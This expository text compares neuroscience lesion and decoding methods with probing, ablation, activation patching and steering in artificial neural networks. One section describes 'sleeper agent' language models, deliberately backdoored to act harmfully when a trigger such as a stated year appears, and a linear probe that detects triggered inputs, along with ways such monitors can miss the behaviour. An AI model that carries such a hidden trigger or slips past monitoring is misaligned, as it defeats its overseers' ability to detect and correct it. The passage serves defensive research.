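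Silencing the right S1 made the mice say "yes" more often, even when the whisker had not moved. Silencing both sides had no significant effect on the bias or the detection threshold, and reduced sensitivity only slightly. A simple loss of information does not explain these results, because silencing the right S1 should then have done little, and silencing both sides should have done at least as much harm as silencing the left. Silencing the left S1 still reduced "yes" answers in mice trained to lick left for "yes", so the bias was not just a preference for one spout.

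The superior colliculus, in the midbrain, receives whisker signals both from S1 and directly from the brainstem. Silencing it on one side or both had much the same effects on bias as silencing S1. Nam and colleagues then recorded from both structures on the left while silencing the left S1. They trained classifiers on trials with the laser off and tested them on other trials with the laser off or on:

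| Decoded variable | Recorded area | Laser off | Left S1 silenced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisker movement | S1 | 74.1% | 50.0% |
| Whisker movement | Superior colliculus | 70.6% | 66.3% |
| Choice | S1 | 71.5% | 50.8% |
| Choice | Superior colliculus | 75.4% | 79.1% |

With the laser off, decoding did not indicate which area was the source of the choice. When S1 was silenced, only activity in the colliculus still predicted the mouse's choice. Across stimulus strengths, the changes in the colliculus also resembled the changes in behaviour more closely than the changes in S1 did.

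The drop to chance in S1 is expected when most of its neurons have stopped firing. It suggests that the remaining S1 activity did not guide the remaining choices, but not that the mice ignore S1 when it is working. Lesions provided a more direct test. After the researchers destroyed part of the left colliculus, silencing the left S1 no longer reduced "yes" answers, which suggests that S1's effect normally passes through the colliculus. However, the lesions had already made detection much worse, so there was less performance left to lose.

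These results raise a question about the earlier experiments with gratings, in which Zatka-Haas and colleagues also silenced one hemisphere at a time. When Coen and colleagues silenced visual cortex on both sides, mice still chose the side with the grating less often, so this area does seem to supply information that they use. When they silenced secondary motor cortex on both sides, the mice responded more slowly but their choices did not shift. Part of the bias from silencing one side of the frontal cortex may therefore come from an imbalance between the hemispheres, which is one kind of off-target effect.

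### A microprocessor as a test case

Nobody understands the brain well enough to check whether these methods give the right answers about it. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording therefore tried them on a chip that engineers designed and fully understand, the MOS 6502 from early home computers and games consoles. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), they simulated the chip and treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as its behaviours.

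Jonas and Kording removed each of the roughly 3,500 transistors in a simulated microprocessor, one at a time, and checked whether the chip could still start each of three games. Removing any one of about 1,600 transistors made no difference, while removing any one of another 1,600 or so stopped all three games. Each of the remaining few hundred stopped one or two games when removed. By the usual logic of lesion studies, a transistor whose removal stopped only Donkey Kong would be considered specialized for that game.

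But no transistor has the function of running Donkey Kong. Transistors form small circuits that do simple operations, such as adding two binary digits. Destroying a transistor can remove an operation that one or more games may depend on, and those games then fail. The lesion results correctly showed which transistors each game needed under those conditions, but were misleading about what those transistors do.

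The recordings were also misleading. The activity of some transistors varied strongly with the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, much as a visual neuron's firing varies with the orientation of a stripe. But these transistors affect brightness only indirectly. A researcher could find that a transistor carries information about the picture and is necessary for the game without learning that it helps to add numbers.

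These failures arise because the games are poor tests of the chip's basic operations. Noise, missing data and compensation cannot explain them, because the simulation is exact and the chip doesn't adapt to damage. Small programs, some that add and some that only move data, would reveal more than the games do. The comparison may be too harsh on neuroscience, though. Brain areas differ in their inputs and outputs, so researchers who silence visual cortex already have good reason to choose a visual task. Their conclusions are least reliable when they name an area's function after the one task they tested.

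### Sharing out the credit among several units

As in the two-unit example, removing one part at a time can miss the contribution of parts that can substitute for each other. Suppose a network performs 30 percentage points above chance when unit C and at least one of units A and B are working, and at chance otherwise. Removing only A or only B changes nothing, while removing C reduces performance to chance. From these single removals, C appears to be responsible for all 30 points, but it contributes nothing unless A or B is also working.

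The *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley devised to divide the proceeds of a joint effort fairly, takes every combination into account. Start with no units, add them one at a time, and credit each unit with the improvement when it joins. Then average over all possible orders:

| Order of adding | Credit to A | Credit to B | Credit to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 0 | 30 |
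| B, A, C | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| C, A, B | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Average | 5 | 5 | 20 |

The averages always add up to the performance of the whole network, here 30 points. A unit that makes performance worse can have a negative value. Silencing can also reveal such opposing influences in brains. *Retrosplenial cortex enables context-dependent goal-directed sensorimotor transformation* reports that silencing one part of the cortex made mice respond more often to a whisker stimulus.

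Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues (2024), in *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions*, extended the method to signals that change over time. They divided the output at each moment among the units, rather than dividing a performance score. They began with 30 sine waves feeding one artificial neuron. When the neuron added its inputs, each input's contribution was identical to its activity, and when it doubled the sum, each contribution doubled. When it passed the sum through a curve that flattens at high and low values, the contributions became distorted, because the effect of each input depended on all the others.

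They then trained a network of 36 units to continue an irregular time series. The connections among the units were random and fixed, and training adjusted only the weights from the units to the output. Because 36 units have about 69 billion combinations, the researchers estimated the contributions from a sample.

A unit's activity did not reliably indicate how much it contributed to the output. One unit's activity stayed between −0.0003 and 0.007, yet it contributed substantially. Some units' contributions rose and fell with their activity, while others moved in the opposite direction or showed no relation to it. Three units with very similar activity made quite different contributions. Part of the mismatch came from the output weights, since a large weight magnifies a small signal. The rest came from interactions between units, because removing one unit also changes the activity of the units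 it connects to.

Fakhar and colleagues compared each unit's contribution with its raw activity, not with the information a decoder could extract from it. A decoder can rescale a tiny signal and recover its information perfectly, so the experiment does not measure how often decoding identifies the wrong units. The contributions are also averages over networks with many units missing, where activity may be unlike any in the intact network. Much of a unit's measured contribution could therefore come from its effect in a badly damaged network.

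The full method would be hard to apply to a brain. The 52 sites in the mouse experiments allow about 4.5 quadrillion combinations, and testing even a good sample of them would require silencing many sites at once. Shapley values would also not solve the microprocessor problem, because they would divide the credit for Donkey Kong fairly among the chip's transistors, including those that supply power or keep time, without showing which ones add numbers.

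## Probing artificial neural networks for information they may not use

Engineers designed the microprocessor, so Jonas and Kording knew what its parts did. The internal workings of an artificial neural network result from training instead of design, but researchers can record every value inside the network and repeat any computation exactly.

An artificial neural network consists of layers of units. Each unit typically takes a weighted sum of the values in the layer before it, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes on the result, called its activation. A *probe* is a classifier that researchers train to predict some property of the input, such as the tense of a sentence, from the activations in one layer, without changing the network.

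Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing Artificial Neural Networks*, trace probing to neuroscience. The probe corresponds to the brain decoder, the layer to a brain region, and the layer's activations to a pattern of brain activity. The problem of the retina also applies to artificial networks, because in many of them the early layers carry at least as much information about the input as the later ones.

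### A network that adds three numbers

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, give an example small enough to check by hand. A network receives three digits x, y and z and outputs their sum. It has three hidden units:

h₁ = x + y

h₂ = x + y + z

h₃ = z

output = 0 × h₁ + 1 × h₂ + 0 × h₃

For the inputs 2, 3 and 4, the hidden units h₁, h₂ and h₃ hold 5, 9 and 4, and the output is 9. Only h₂, which adds all three numbers at once, affects the output. If a researcher changes h₁ from 5 to 50, the output is still 9. Yet a probe can recover x + y from h₁ without error, and z from h₃. From these probe results alone, a researcher might wrongly conclude that the network adds the first two numbers and then adds the third.

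A researcher who relied on probe accuracy would even pick the wrong unit. If the three digits are random and independent, the best linear prediction from h₂ explains only two-thirds of the variance in x + y, whereas h₁ explains all of it.

Geiger and colleagues chose their network's weights by hand, so their example proves that information a network doesn't use can be perfectly decodable, but it doesn't show how often this happens in networks that learn from data.

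### Random labels as a control

Researchers first worried about a different problem, that a probe might succeed by learning the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied this problem in ELMo, a language model whose activations for a word depend on the rest of the sentence. They trained probes to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech, such as singular noun.

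They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which it kept wherever it appeared. These tags follow no rule, so a probe can learn them only by memorising them word by word. *Selectivity* is the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones:

| Activations | Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, first layer | Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
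| ELMo, first layer | One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| ELMo, first layer | One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
| ELMo, second layer | Linear | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| Untrained layer on ELMo's word vectors | Linear | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |

Accuracy varies a great deal on the random tags but hardly at all on the real ones, even when the layer that combines words into context is untrained. The large probe can memorise nearly all the random tags, so its 97.3 per cent accuracy on the real tags is weak evidence of how ELMo organises parts of speech. Comparing ELMo's layers by selectivity instead of accuracy also reverses their order. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes do slightly better on the first layer because they can identify individual words more easily there, not because it represents parts of speech better.

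Restricting the probe can make it less accurate. In finding which word each word depends on grammatically, a probe with a hidden layer was right 92.3 per cent of the time and a simpler one 89.0 per cent. The simpler probe apparently missed some of the information about sentence structure.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need baselines but objects that the control task's random tags make it unnatural. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best strategy is simply to memorise each word's tag.

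*Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a case where selectivity conflicts with other evidence. Its method gets the tag by prompting the language model, without a separate classifier. It reached 74.5 per cent accuracy on random tags and about 94 per cent on real ones, which made it look like the least selective method in the comparison, although another test had indicated the opposite. The control depends on activations containing no information about the random tags. But each word's identity determines its random tag, and activations usually carry information about word identity.

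### Measuring how much a probe has to learn

Selectivity depends on the size of the probe, which researchers must choose. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, largely avoid this choice by measuring the effort needed to extract a property.

Suppose two people both have the activations for every word, but only one knows the tags and must send them to the other in as few bits as possible. Sending a tag to which a probe assigns probability p takes −log₂ p bits. That is 5.5 bits per word if 45 tags are equally likely, but only 0.04 bits if the probe gives the correct tag a probability of 0.97.

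The receiver doesn't have the trained probe, so the total must also include the cost of conveying what it has learned. In the *online code*, the sender first transmits a small block of t₁ tags without compression. Both people train identical probes on that block, use them to compress the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. With K possible tags and S blocks, the total length is

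L = t₁ log₂ K − [log₂ p₁(block 2) + log₂ p₂(block 3) + … + log₂ p_{S−1}(block S)]

where pᵢ is the probability that the probe trained on the first i blocks gives to the correct tags in the next one. If the activations reflect the property in a simple way, the probe learns it from few examples and starts saving bits early.

Voita and Titov applied this to Hewitt and Liang's task, using a probe with two hidden layers. On ELMo's first layer, the probe's accuracy was 97.5 per cent for real tags and 91.9 per cent for random ones, but the code lengths were 96 and 515 kilobits. A second method, which directly counts the bits needed to encode the probe's weights, gave 85 and 470 kilobits. On the word vectors below that layer, the probe was more accurate for random tags than for real ones, at 96.3 against 93.7 per cent, so selectivity was negative. The real tags still had the shorter code, at 173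 kilobits against 302. The results changed little across ten probe settings.

Description length therefore distinguishes a regularity in the activations from a list that the probe has memorised, but it does not measure whether the network uses that regularity. In the three-number network, a probe can recover x + y by copying h₁, which is about as short as a rule can be, even though nothing in the network depends on h₁.

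### Properties the task does not need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether neural networks carry information they don't need. They trained networks to read two sentences and decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Researchers often probed such networks for properties like tense and took a successful probe as a sign that the network relied on the property.

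Ravichander and colleagues removed any reason to rely on tense by training some networks only on the 69,652 pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense could not help these networks to choose an answer, because it never varied. They trained other networks on equally many pairs of mixed tense, then probed both kinds with sentences in the past and present. They did the same for whether the subject or the object was singular or plural. For one type of network, which averages its activations over the words of a sentence, the probes' accuracies were:

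| Property | Varied during training | Constant during training |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Number of the subject | 79.5% | 78.8% |
| Number of the object | 76.1% | 75.5% |

Chance was 50 per cent. The gap was at most 2.6 percentage points across all four types of network and all three properties. The probes could not have succeeded by memorising words, because the relevant words in the test sentences had not appeared in the probes' training sentences.

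Much of the information came from the word vectors that the networks started with, which had been trained earlier on a large body of text, rather than from training on the sentence task. When the researchers started from random vectors and trained on the full set of pairs, accuracy for tense fell from 82.5 to 61.4 per cent in the averaging network. In another experiment, with artificial data, probes decoded a property from the networks with accuracy well above chance, even though the property was random noise with respect to the task.

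These experiments address a limitation of the hand-built example, because ordinary training produced their networks. But they show only that the networks didn't *need* the property, not that they didn't use it. A network trained only on past-tense sentences might still respond differently to present-tense sentences, because training never penalised it for doing so. Ravichander and colleagues could have tested this by changing the information about tense inside the network and checking whether its answers changed. They also left transformers, the design behind today's language models, to later work.

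### Probes and interventions on the same network

Geiger and colleagues made a more direct comparison in BERT, a transformer. They trained it on sentence pairs with complicated combinations of "every", "some", "no" and "not", and it reached 88 per cent accuracy on new pairs. To solve such a problem step by step, one would work out how the two sentences' object phrases relate, for instance whether one implies the other, and then combine this with the rest.

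Probes could decode that relation from nearly every location the researchers examined. At each location, they then copied the activations from one pair of sentences into the network while it processed another pair, and checked whether its answer changed as it should if the relation had changed. The answer changed this way at only a few locations.

Using selectivity did not make the probe results agree with the intervention results. The control task for whole phrases was so hard that control probes performed near chance everywhere. Subtracting their accuracy lowered every score by about the same amount and left the map unchanged. For words such as "every" and "not", there were so few combinations that a probe could memorise them all, and selectivity was near zero whether or not the network used the information.

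The interventions may understate how widely the network uses the relation, because altering one location can have little effect if another holds a copy, as in the two-unit example. Even so, the interventions distinguish between locations that give the same probe results.

### Recent evidence from larger models

Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, may show decodable information going unused on a larger scale. In many of them, an image encoder turns the picture into activations, which a language model uses to produce text. *VLMs have Tunnel Vision* (2025) cites research suggesting that some failures to recognise basic shapes or do simple visual arithmetic arise in the language model, even though the image encoder represents the picture adequately.

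If so, the picture's details reach the language model but do not guide its answer as they should. Either the model does not use details that it could use, or the details are in a format it cannot use. To find out which, researchers would have to alter the details within the language model and see whether the answer changed.

Some recent probes predict the effect of an intervention instead of a property of the input. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) studied the language models LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. It used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another, to test whether each internal state from the models' step-by-step reasoning would recover the correct answer. Probes then had to predict from the state whether the patch would work.

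States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often than later ones, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position, which preserves the success rate at each position but removes any other link between states and labels. They measured performance as the probability that a probe ranks a successful state above an unsuccessful one, the same quantity as choice probability in neuroscience. All 50 real probes outperformed their controls, by an average of 0.28 in LLaMA and 0.26 in Qwen.

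These probes therefore detect a feature that correlates with a state's causal effect. They do not show that this feature produces the effect, because it may only accompany the part of the state that does.

A study of a very small model suggests a further limit on what decoding shows. In *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, Truong (2026) repeatedly interrupted the training of a one-layer transformer with a brief change to the training procedure and measured how its later errors changed. Fifteen measurements of the network's internal state helped predict how this response varied within a training run. Truong then used them to look for networks in other runs that would respond alike. The measurements appeared to improve the matches by 16.1 per cent, but measurements partly shuffled between runs did at least as well 30 per cent of the time.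 A trained decoder can give irrelevant measurements little weight, but a comparison based on distance includes them all. Strong but irrelevant features can dominate a representational dissimilarity matrix in a similar way.

### What probes are good for

In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) accept that probing alone cannot show which information a model uses. They recommend using it to compare layers, check whether a model encodes sensitive information and find candidates for intervention.

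One advantage of probing is that it takes less computing time than intervening. Geiger and colleagues report times that imply about 40 hours to probe BERT for every variable at every location, including eight settings of the probe, and about 177 hours for the interventions. The difference grows with the number of examples, because testing all swaps among 1,000 examples takes a million runs, while probing takes only one run per example.

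Researchers can also use a probe to decide what to change in a network. A property may be spread over hundreds of units, none of which looks important alone. The probe's weights define a direction in the space of activations, and Ivanova and colleagues note that researchers can remove or alter activity along this direction to test whether behaviour depends on it. They add that simpler probes might be more likely to find directions that affect behaviour, but that nobody had shown this systematically.

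For monitoring, a property can be worth detecting even if the model doesn't use it. Barez and colleagues describe work by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) on "sleeper agents", models that researchers had deliberately trained to behave normally until a trigger appeared, such as a statement that the year is 2024. The detector needed no examples of the trigger or of the harmful behaviour. It came from pairs of short dialogues in which an assistant answers "yes" or "no" to a question such as whether it is doing something dangerous:

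u = (mean activation for "yes") − (mean activation for "no")

The score for a new input with activations h is the dot product h · u, the sum of each activation multiplied by the matching entry of u. This score ranked triggered inputs above normal ones more than 99 per cent of the time. MacDiarmid and colleagues think this worked because the trigger changed the activations so much that many directions would separate the two kinds of input. The difference might be smaller in a model that had become deceptive without being deliberately trained to.

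Even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms if the behaviour is rare. Suppose one input in 10,000 triggers the behaviour, and the monitor catches 99 per cent of these inputs while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the rest. Out of a million inputs, it would flag 99 that trigger the behaviour and 9,999 that do not. Barez and colleagues accordingly list early detection, followed by further analysis, as an appropriate use of probes, but they do not include judging a model's safety from probe results.

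A monitor that relies on information the model does not use can also fail after further training or on unfamiliar inputs. Either could remove the signal but leave the behaviour intact, and the monitor would then miss the cases it was built to detect. If the behaviour depended on the signal, removing the signal would change the behaviour too.

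## Intervening on artificial neural networks

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes how researchers turned to interventions because a probe's score doesn't depend on how the network uses its activations. In an intervention, the researcher changes some activations while the network processes an input, lets the later layers run as usual, and compares the new output with the original.

### Removing units

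The simplest intervention is *ablation*, the counterpart of a lesion. The researcher fixes a unit's activation at a constant, usually zero or the unit's average, and measures how much worse the network performs.

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, used ablation to test whether units that respond mainly to one class of image matter most. They borrowed a measure of selectivity from neuroscience:

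selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average for all other classes. A unit that averages 6 for cats and 2 for everything else scores 0.5. In a network that classified handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from ablating it was only 0.095. In one that classified small colour photographs, it was −0.428, so ablating the more selective units tended to do less damage.

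Ablating a unit can barely change a network's overall accuracy but greatly reduce its accuracy on a few classes. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, ablated a unit that responded to beds in a network trained to recognise 365 kinds of place. Overall accuracy fell from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms. With 365 classes, a loss of 23 points in one of them lowers the overall figure by 0.06 points. A unit's selectivity predicted the overall loss poorly but predicted the largest loss in any one class reasonably well. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) likewise found some units that mattered for most classes, some for a few and some for none.

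Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, then asked whether networks need to develop selective units in the first place. Ablation cannot answer this, because it removes a unit from a network that learned its task with the unit in place. They instead changed what training rewards:

loss = classification error − α × (average selectivity)

A negative α penalises selectivity. In one network, this penalty could reduce average selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without any loss of accuracy, or almost to zero with a loss of about 2 points. In another, reducing selectivity raised accuracy by more than 2 points. Increasing selectivity lowered accuracy in every network tested.

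Networks can therefore classify images well without class-selective units. But a network that has such units may still rely on them, as the place-recognition network relied on its bed unit to recognise bedrooms.

### Erasing a direction

Ablating one unit reveals little about a feature that many units carry. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) examined units in a language model that distinguish function words, such as "the", from content words. Ablating one of them barely changed the model's predictions. The paper attributes this to redundancy and recommends simultaneously removing the feature from every unit that carries it.

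To remove a feature from every unit, a researcher finds the direction in activation space along which it varies, a vector u of length 1, and subtracts each activation pattern's component along it:

h′ = h − (h · u)u

With two units, let h = (5, 0) and u = (0.6, 0.8). Then h · u = 3 and h′ = h − 3u = (3.2, −2.4), which has no component along u.

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used this operation to test which grammatical information BERT relies on when it predicts words. They trained a linear probe for a property, erased the directions it used, trained a new probe on what remained, and repeated this until a probe did hardly better than always guessing the most common label. They then had BERT predict words from the remaining activity. Removing any large set of directions could make BERT's predictions worse, so they also removed the same number of random directions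 as a control.

In the main experiment the words were visible in the input, and BERT named 94 per cent of them correctly before any erasure:

| Property erased | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Words correct after erasure | Words correct after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation to another word | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
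| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe could detect the start of a phrase almost as accurately as it could identify the 45 parts of speech. But erasing information about parts of speech harmed word prediction far more than removing random directions did, while erasing information about phrase boundaries did not harm it. This is good evidence that word prediction at this stage depends on parts of speech and not on phrase boundaries.

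Elazar and colleagues also conclude that probe accuracy is unrelated to a property's importance, because the two were almost uncorrelated across the six properties. The data support this less well. Ranking the properties by how much damage their removal caused gives the same order as ranking them by how many directions were removed. Erasing grammatical relations left only about 30 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activation patterns, and removing random directions instead did nearly as much damage. Subtracting the damage from random removal raises the correlation with probe accuracy to about 0.6, though six properties are too few to establish either figure. Belinkov also cites a study by Lovering and colleagues in which properties that were easier to extract, as measured by description length, tended to guide a model's predictions.

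The result for phrase boundaries also depends on the task. When the researchers hid the word, BERT predicted it correctly from context 57.7 per cent of the time. Erasing information about where phrases end lowered this to 56.2 per cent, while removing random directions lowered it only to 57.3 per cent. BERT may therefore make slight use of phrase boundaries when it predicts a hidden word.

### When erasure removes too much

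Erasing a property also removes whatever correlates with it. A word's grammatical role, for instance, correlates with its position in the sentence. Strokes cause a similar problem in lesion studies, because they damage neighbouring areas together.

Elazar and colleagues checked whether erasing a property from BERT also destroyed other useful information by giving the model the correct label for that property and retraining its output stage. For grammatical relations, accuracy rose from 7.1 per cent to only 73.8 per cent, so the erasure had destroyed other useful information too.

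Full recovery would not prove that the erasure was precise. After the 12 parts of speech were erased, retraining with the correct labels raised accuracy to 97.3 per cent, higher than before the erasure. Such retraining improves even an intact BERT by 3 to 4 points, so it could make up for unrelated information that the erasure destroyed. The method can also remove too little, because it erases only what a linear probe can detect, and later layers may still use the property if it is also encoded nonlinearly.

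### Swapping activations between inputs

In activation patching, the researcher runs the network on a *source* input and saves the activations at some location. They then run it on a *target* input, overwrite the activations at that location with the saved ones, and let the later layers compute the output.

Geiger and colleagues use a version called an *interchange intervention*, which compares the result with the prediction of a hypothesised algorithm. Suppose a network adds three digits, and the hypothesis is that it first computes x + y at some location and then adds z. Take (1, 2, 3) as the target and (4, 5, 6) as the source. If the hypothesis is right, swapping in the source's value at that location replaces 1 + 2 with 4 + 5, and the output should change from 6 to 9 + 3 = 12.

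In the three-number network from the previous section, the swap changes h₁ from 3 to 9, but the output stays at 6 because no later part of the network uses h₁. The hypothesis fails, even though a probe decodes x + y from h₁ without error. Swapping h₂ instead changes the output to 15, the sum for the source input, which shows that h₂ holds the entire answer.

If every possible swap gives the predicted output, the algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of the network, meaning that changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the corresponding activations. Real networks match an algorithm only partly. For BERT, Geiger and colleagues looked for the largest set of examples within which every swap gave the predicted answer. These sets were much smaller for an older type of network that had learned the task poorly than for BERT. The algorithm therefore describes how BERT handles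 only some inputs, and the researchers limit their claim to those.

The variable of interest may not sit in a single unit. Suppose a network that adds three digits has two hidden units, with s = x + y:

a = s + 2z

b = s − z

output = (2a + b)/3

For (1, 2, 3), a is 9, b is 0 and the output is 6. For (4, 5, 6), a is 21 and b is 3. Swapping a alone gives an output of 14 and swapping b alone gives 7, so neither unit seems to hold x + y. But if the researcher sets a to 15 and b to 6, so that s becomes 9 and z stays at 3, the output is 12, as predicted.

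*Distributed alignment search* finds such combinations automatically. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, write the patched pattern as

ĥ = W⁻¹[(I − D)W h_target + D W h_source]

W converts the units' activations into new coordinates, such as s and z. D selects the coordinates to swap, and I is the identity matrix. The search adjusts W until the swaps produce the outputs that the hypothesis predicts, while the network's own weights stay fixed.

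### Steering, and features found by decoding

In *steering*, researchers add a multiple of a vector to the network's activations, rather than activity taken from a particular input. The vector is often the difference between the average activation patterns for two kinds of input. Steering is the closest counterpart to stimulating neurons.

*Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) describes both kinds of perturbation in a model whose units form regions selective for faces, bodies, scenes and objects. Raising activity in a region biased the model towards seeing that region's category, whatever the picture showed. Suppressing the 10 per cent most face-selective units impaired the model's perception of faces. The paper concludes that the regions are both necessary and sufficient for perceiving their categories and likens them to regions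 of the visual cortex. However, like electrically stimulating a face patch in the brain, raising a region's activity doesn't show what the region contributes to perceiving an ordinary picture.

*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) combines decoding and intervention in GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The model had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". The paper used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites an activation pattern as a sum of a few features from a large set. The paper selected ten features, each much more active when a particular name was the right answer.

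The paper then subtracted these features from the model's activity and measured the gap between the scores for the right and wrong names. Language models turn scores into probabilities exponentially, so the initial average gap of 3.71 means the right name was about 41 times as likely as the wrong one. On prompts where a feature's preferred name was the answer, removing that feature reduced the gap by 0.67 on average, roughly halving the ratio. It had almost no effect on other prompts. Removing the top five features together lowered the average gap over all prompts only to 3.47, and the model still chose the right name 98.4 per cent of the time. The features therefore contribute to the answer, but the model can usually answer correctly without them.

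Choosing features by how active they are can also select some that work against the correct output. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) measured how much hidden activity contributes to the output of a vision transformer, a type of image classifier. In deeper layers, the activations represented the picture's class better, but the most active features increasingly differed from those that drove the classification and came to work against the correct answer.

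### Later layers that make up for a loss

Ablation can understate a part's role because later parts of the network compensate, as other brain areas can after an injury. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) studied this *self-repair* in attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between words. Each head adds its output to a running total, and the final total determines the score of every possible next word. A head's *direct effect* is what its own output adds to the score of the correct word.

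If nothing compensates, ablating a head with a direct effect of 0.5 should lower the score by 0.5. Suppose it falls by only 0.2. Then self-repair is the actual change minus the expected one:

−0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3

Rushing and Nanda tested models on a million tokens (words or parts of words), replacing each head's output with its output on unrelated text. They found self-repair in models of several sizes and families, especially in later layers. The repair was incomplete on average and varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes it more than made up for the loss, so ablating the head improved the prediction.

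Some of the repair requires no response from later heads or neurons. Before computing the scores, the model divides the final total by a factor S that is proportional to the total's length. If a head's output points in roughly the same direction as the rest, ablating it shortens the total and reduces the factor to S′. Dividing by a smaller number enlarges everything that remains:

change in score = (S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

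Suppose the correct word has a score of 15, S/S′ is 1.02, and ablation removes a direct effect of 0.5. The score changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21 instead of −0.5, so rescaling alone hides more than half of the head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling may account for about 30 per cent of self-repair. A small set of neurons, which varies between prompts, accounts for some of the rest.

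The result also depends on the replacement value. Setting a head's output to zero can sharply change the length of the total, and in one model it raised the score of the correct word even when the head had been helping. This resembles an off-target effect in an animal, because it disturbs a quantity that affects everything downstream. Morcos and colleagues had found that, in image networks, fixing a unit at its average did more damage than fixing it at zero.

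### Activity outside the natural range

Patching can push a network into a state that no input would produce, as stimulation can in a brain. This may happen even when the source and target patterns are both natural. Suppose the patterns for one class fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin, with (1, 0) and (0, 1) on its edge. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and outside the disc. Grant and colleagues prove that, with enough swaps of individual coordinates, some will produce patterns outside the natural region unless that region is a box aligned with the axes.

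They then tested three common methods: patching along an average difference, rebuilding activations with a sparse autoencoder, and distributed alignment search. All three moved activity further from natural patterns than those patterns differ from one another. Some researchers go much further and multiply a feature's activation by up to 15.

Whether this matters depends on how later layers use the activations. If the next layer uses only the sum of two units, equal and opposite changes to them cancel, as in the two-unit example. Grant and colleagues call such shifts harmless, at least for claims about that layer's output. They call a shift "pernicious" if it activates a pathway that natural inputs don't activate, or changes the network's behaviour in situations the experiment doesn't test. In either case, the output may match the hypothesis even though the network normally works differently.

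Their remedy adds a penalty to the alignment search that keeps patched patterns close to natural ones. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, the penalty reduced the divergence between patched and natural patterns without making the swaps less accurate. On small artificial tasks, a variant made interventions work better on unfamiliar cases. They present this as an initial step, and a pattern that looks natural could still be wrong for the given input.

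### A route that is normally silent

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe how a patched direction can appear to hold a feature when it doesn't. A small example shows how. Suppose a network reports whether a noun is singular or plural, and one of its layers has three units:

- a is −1 for singular and +1 for plural, but nothing reads it
- b is 0 for every natural input, although the output would respond to it
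- c is −1 for singular and +1 for plural

The output is c + 2b, and the network answers "plural" if this is positive. In normal use, only c affects the answer.

Patching the direction that gives a and b equal weight, with a plural noun as the source and a singular noun as the target, adds 1 to both units. Unit a goes from −1 to 0 and b from 0 to 1. Unit c stays at −1, but the output becomes −1 + 2 = 1, which means "plural". Patching from singular to plural or the other way round always gives the right answer, so the direction passes the test, although neither a nor b normally affects the output.

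The patch works because a supplies information about the noun and b supplies a route to the output, which Makelov and colleagues call a "dormant parallel pathway". An alignment search scores directions by whether they give the predicted output, so it doesn't favor c. Stimulation in a brain carries the same risk if it excites a cell that almost never fires naturally. In the network, the researcher can test the parts separately. Patching a alone doesn't change the output, and patching b alone replaces 0 with 0.

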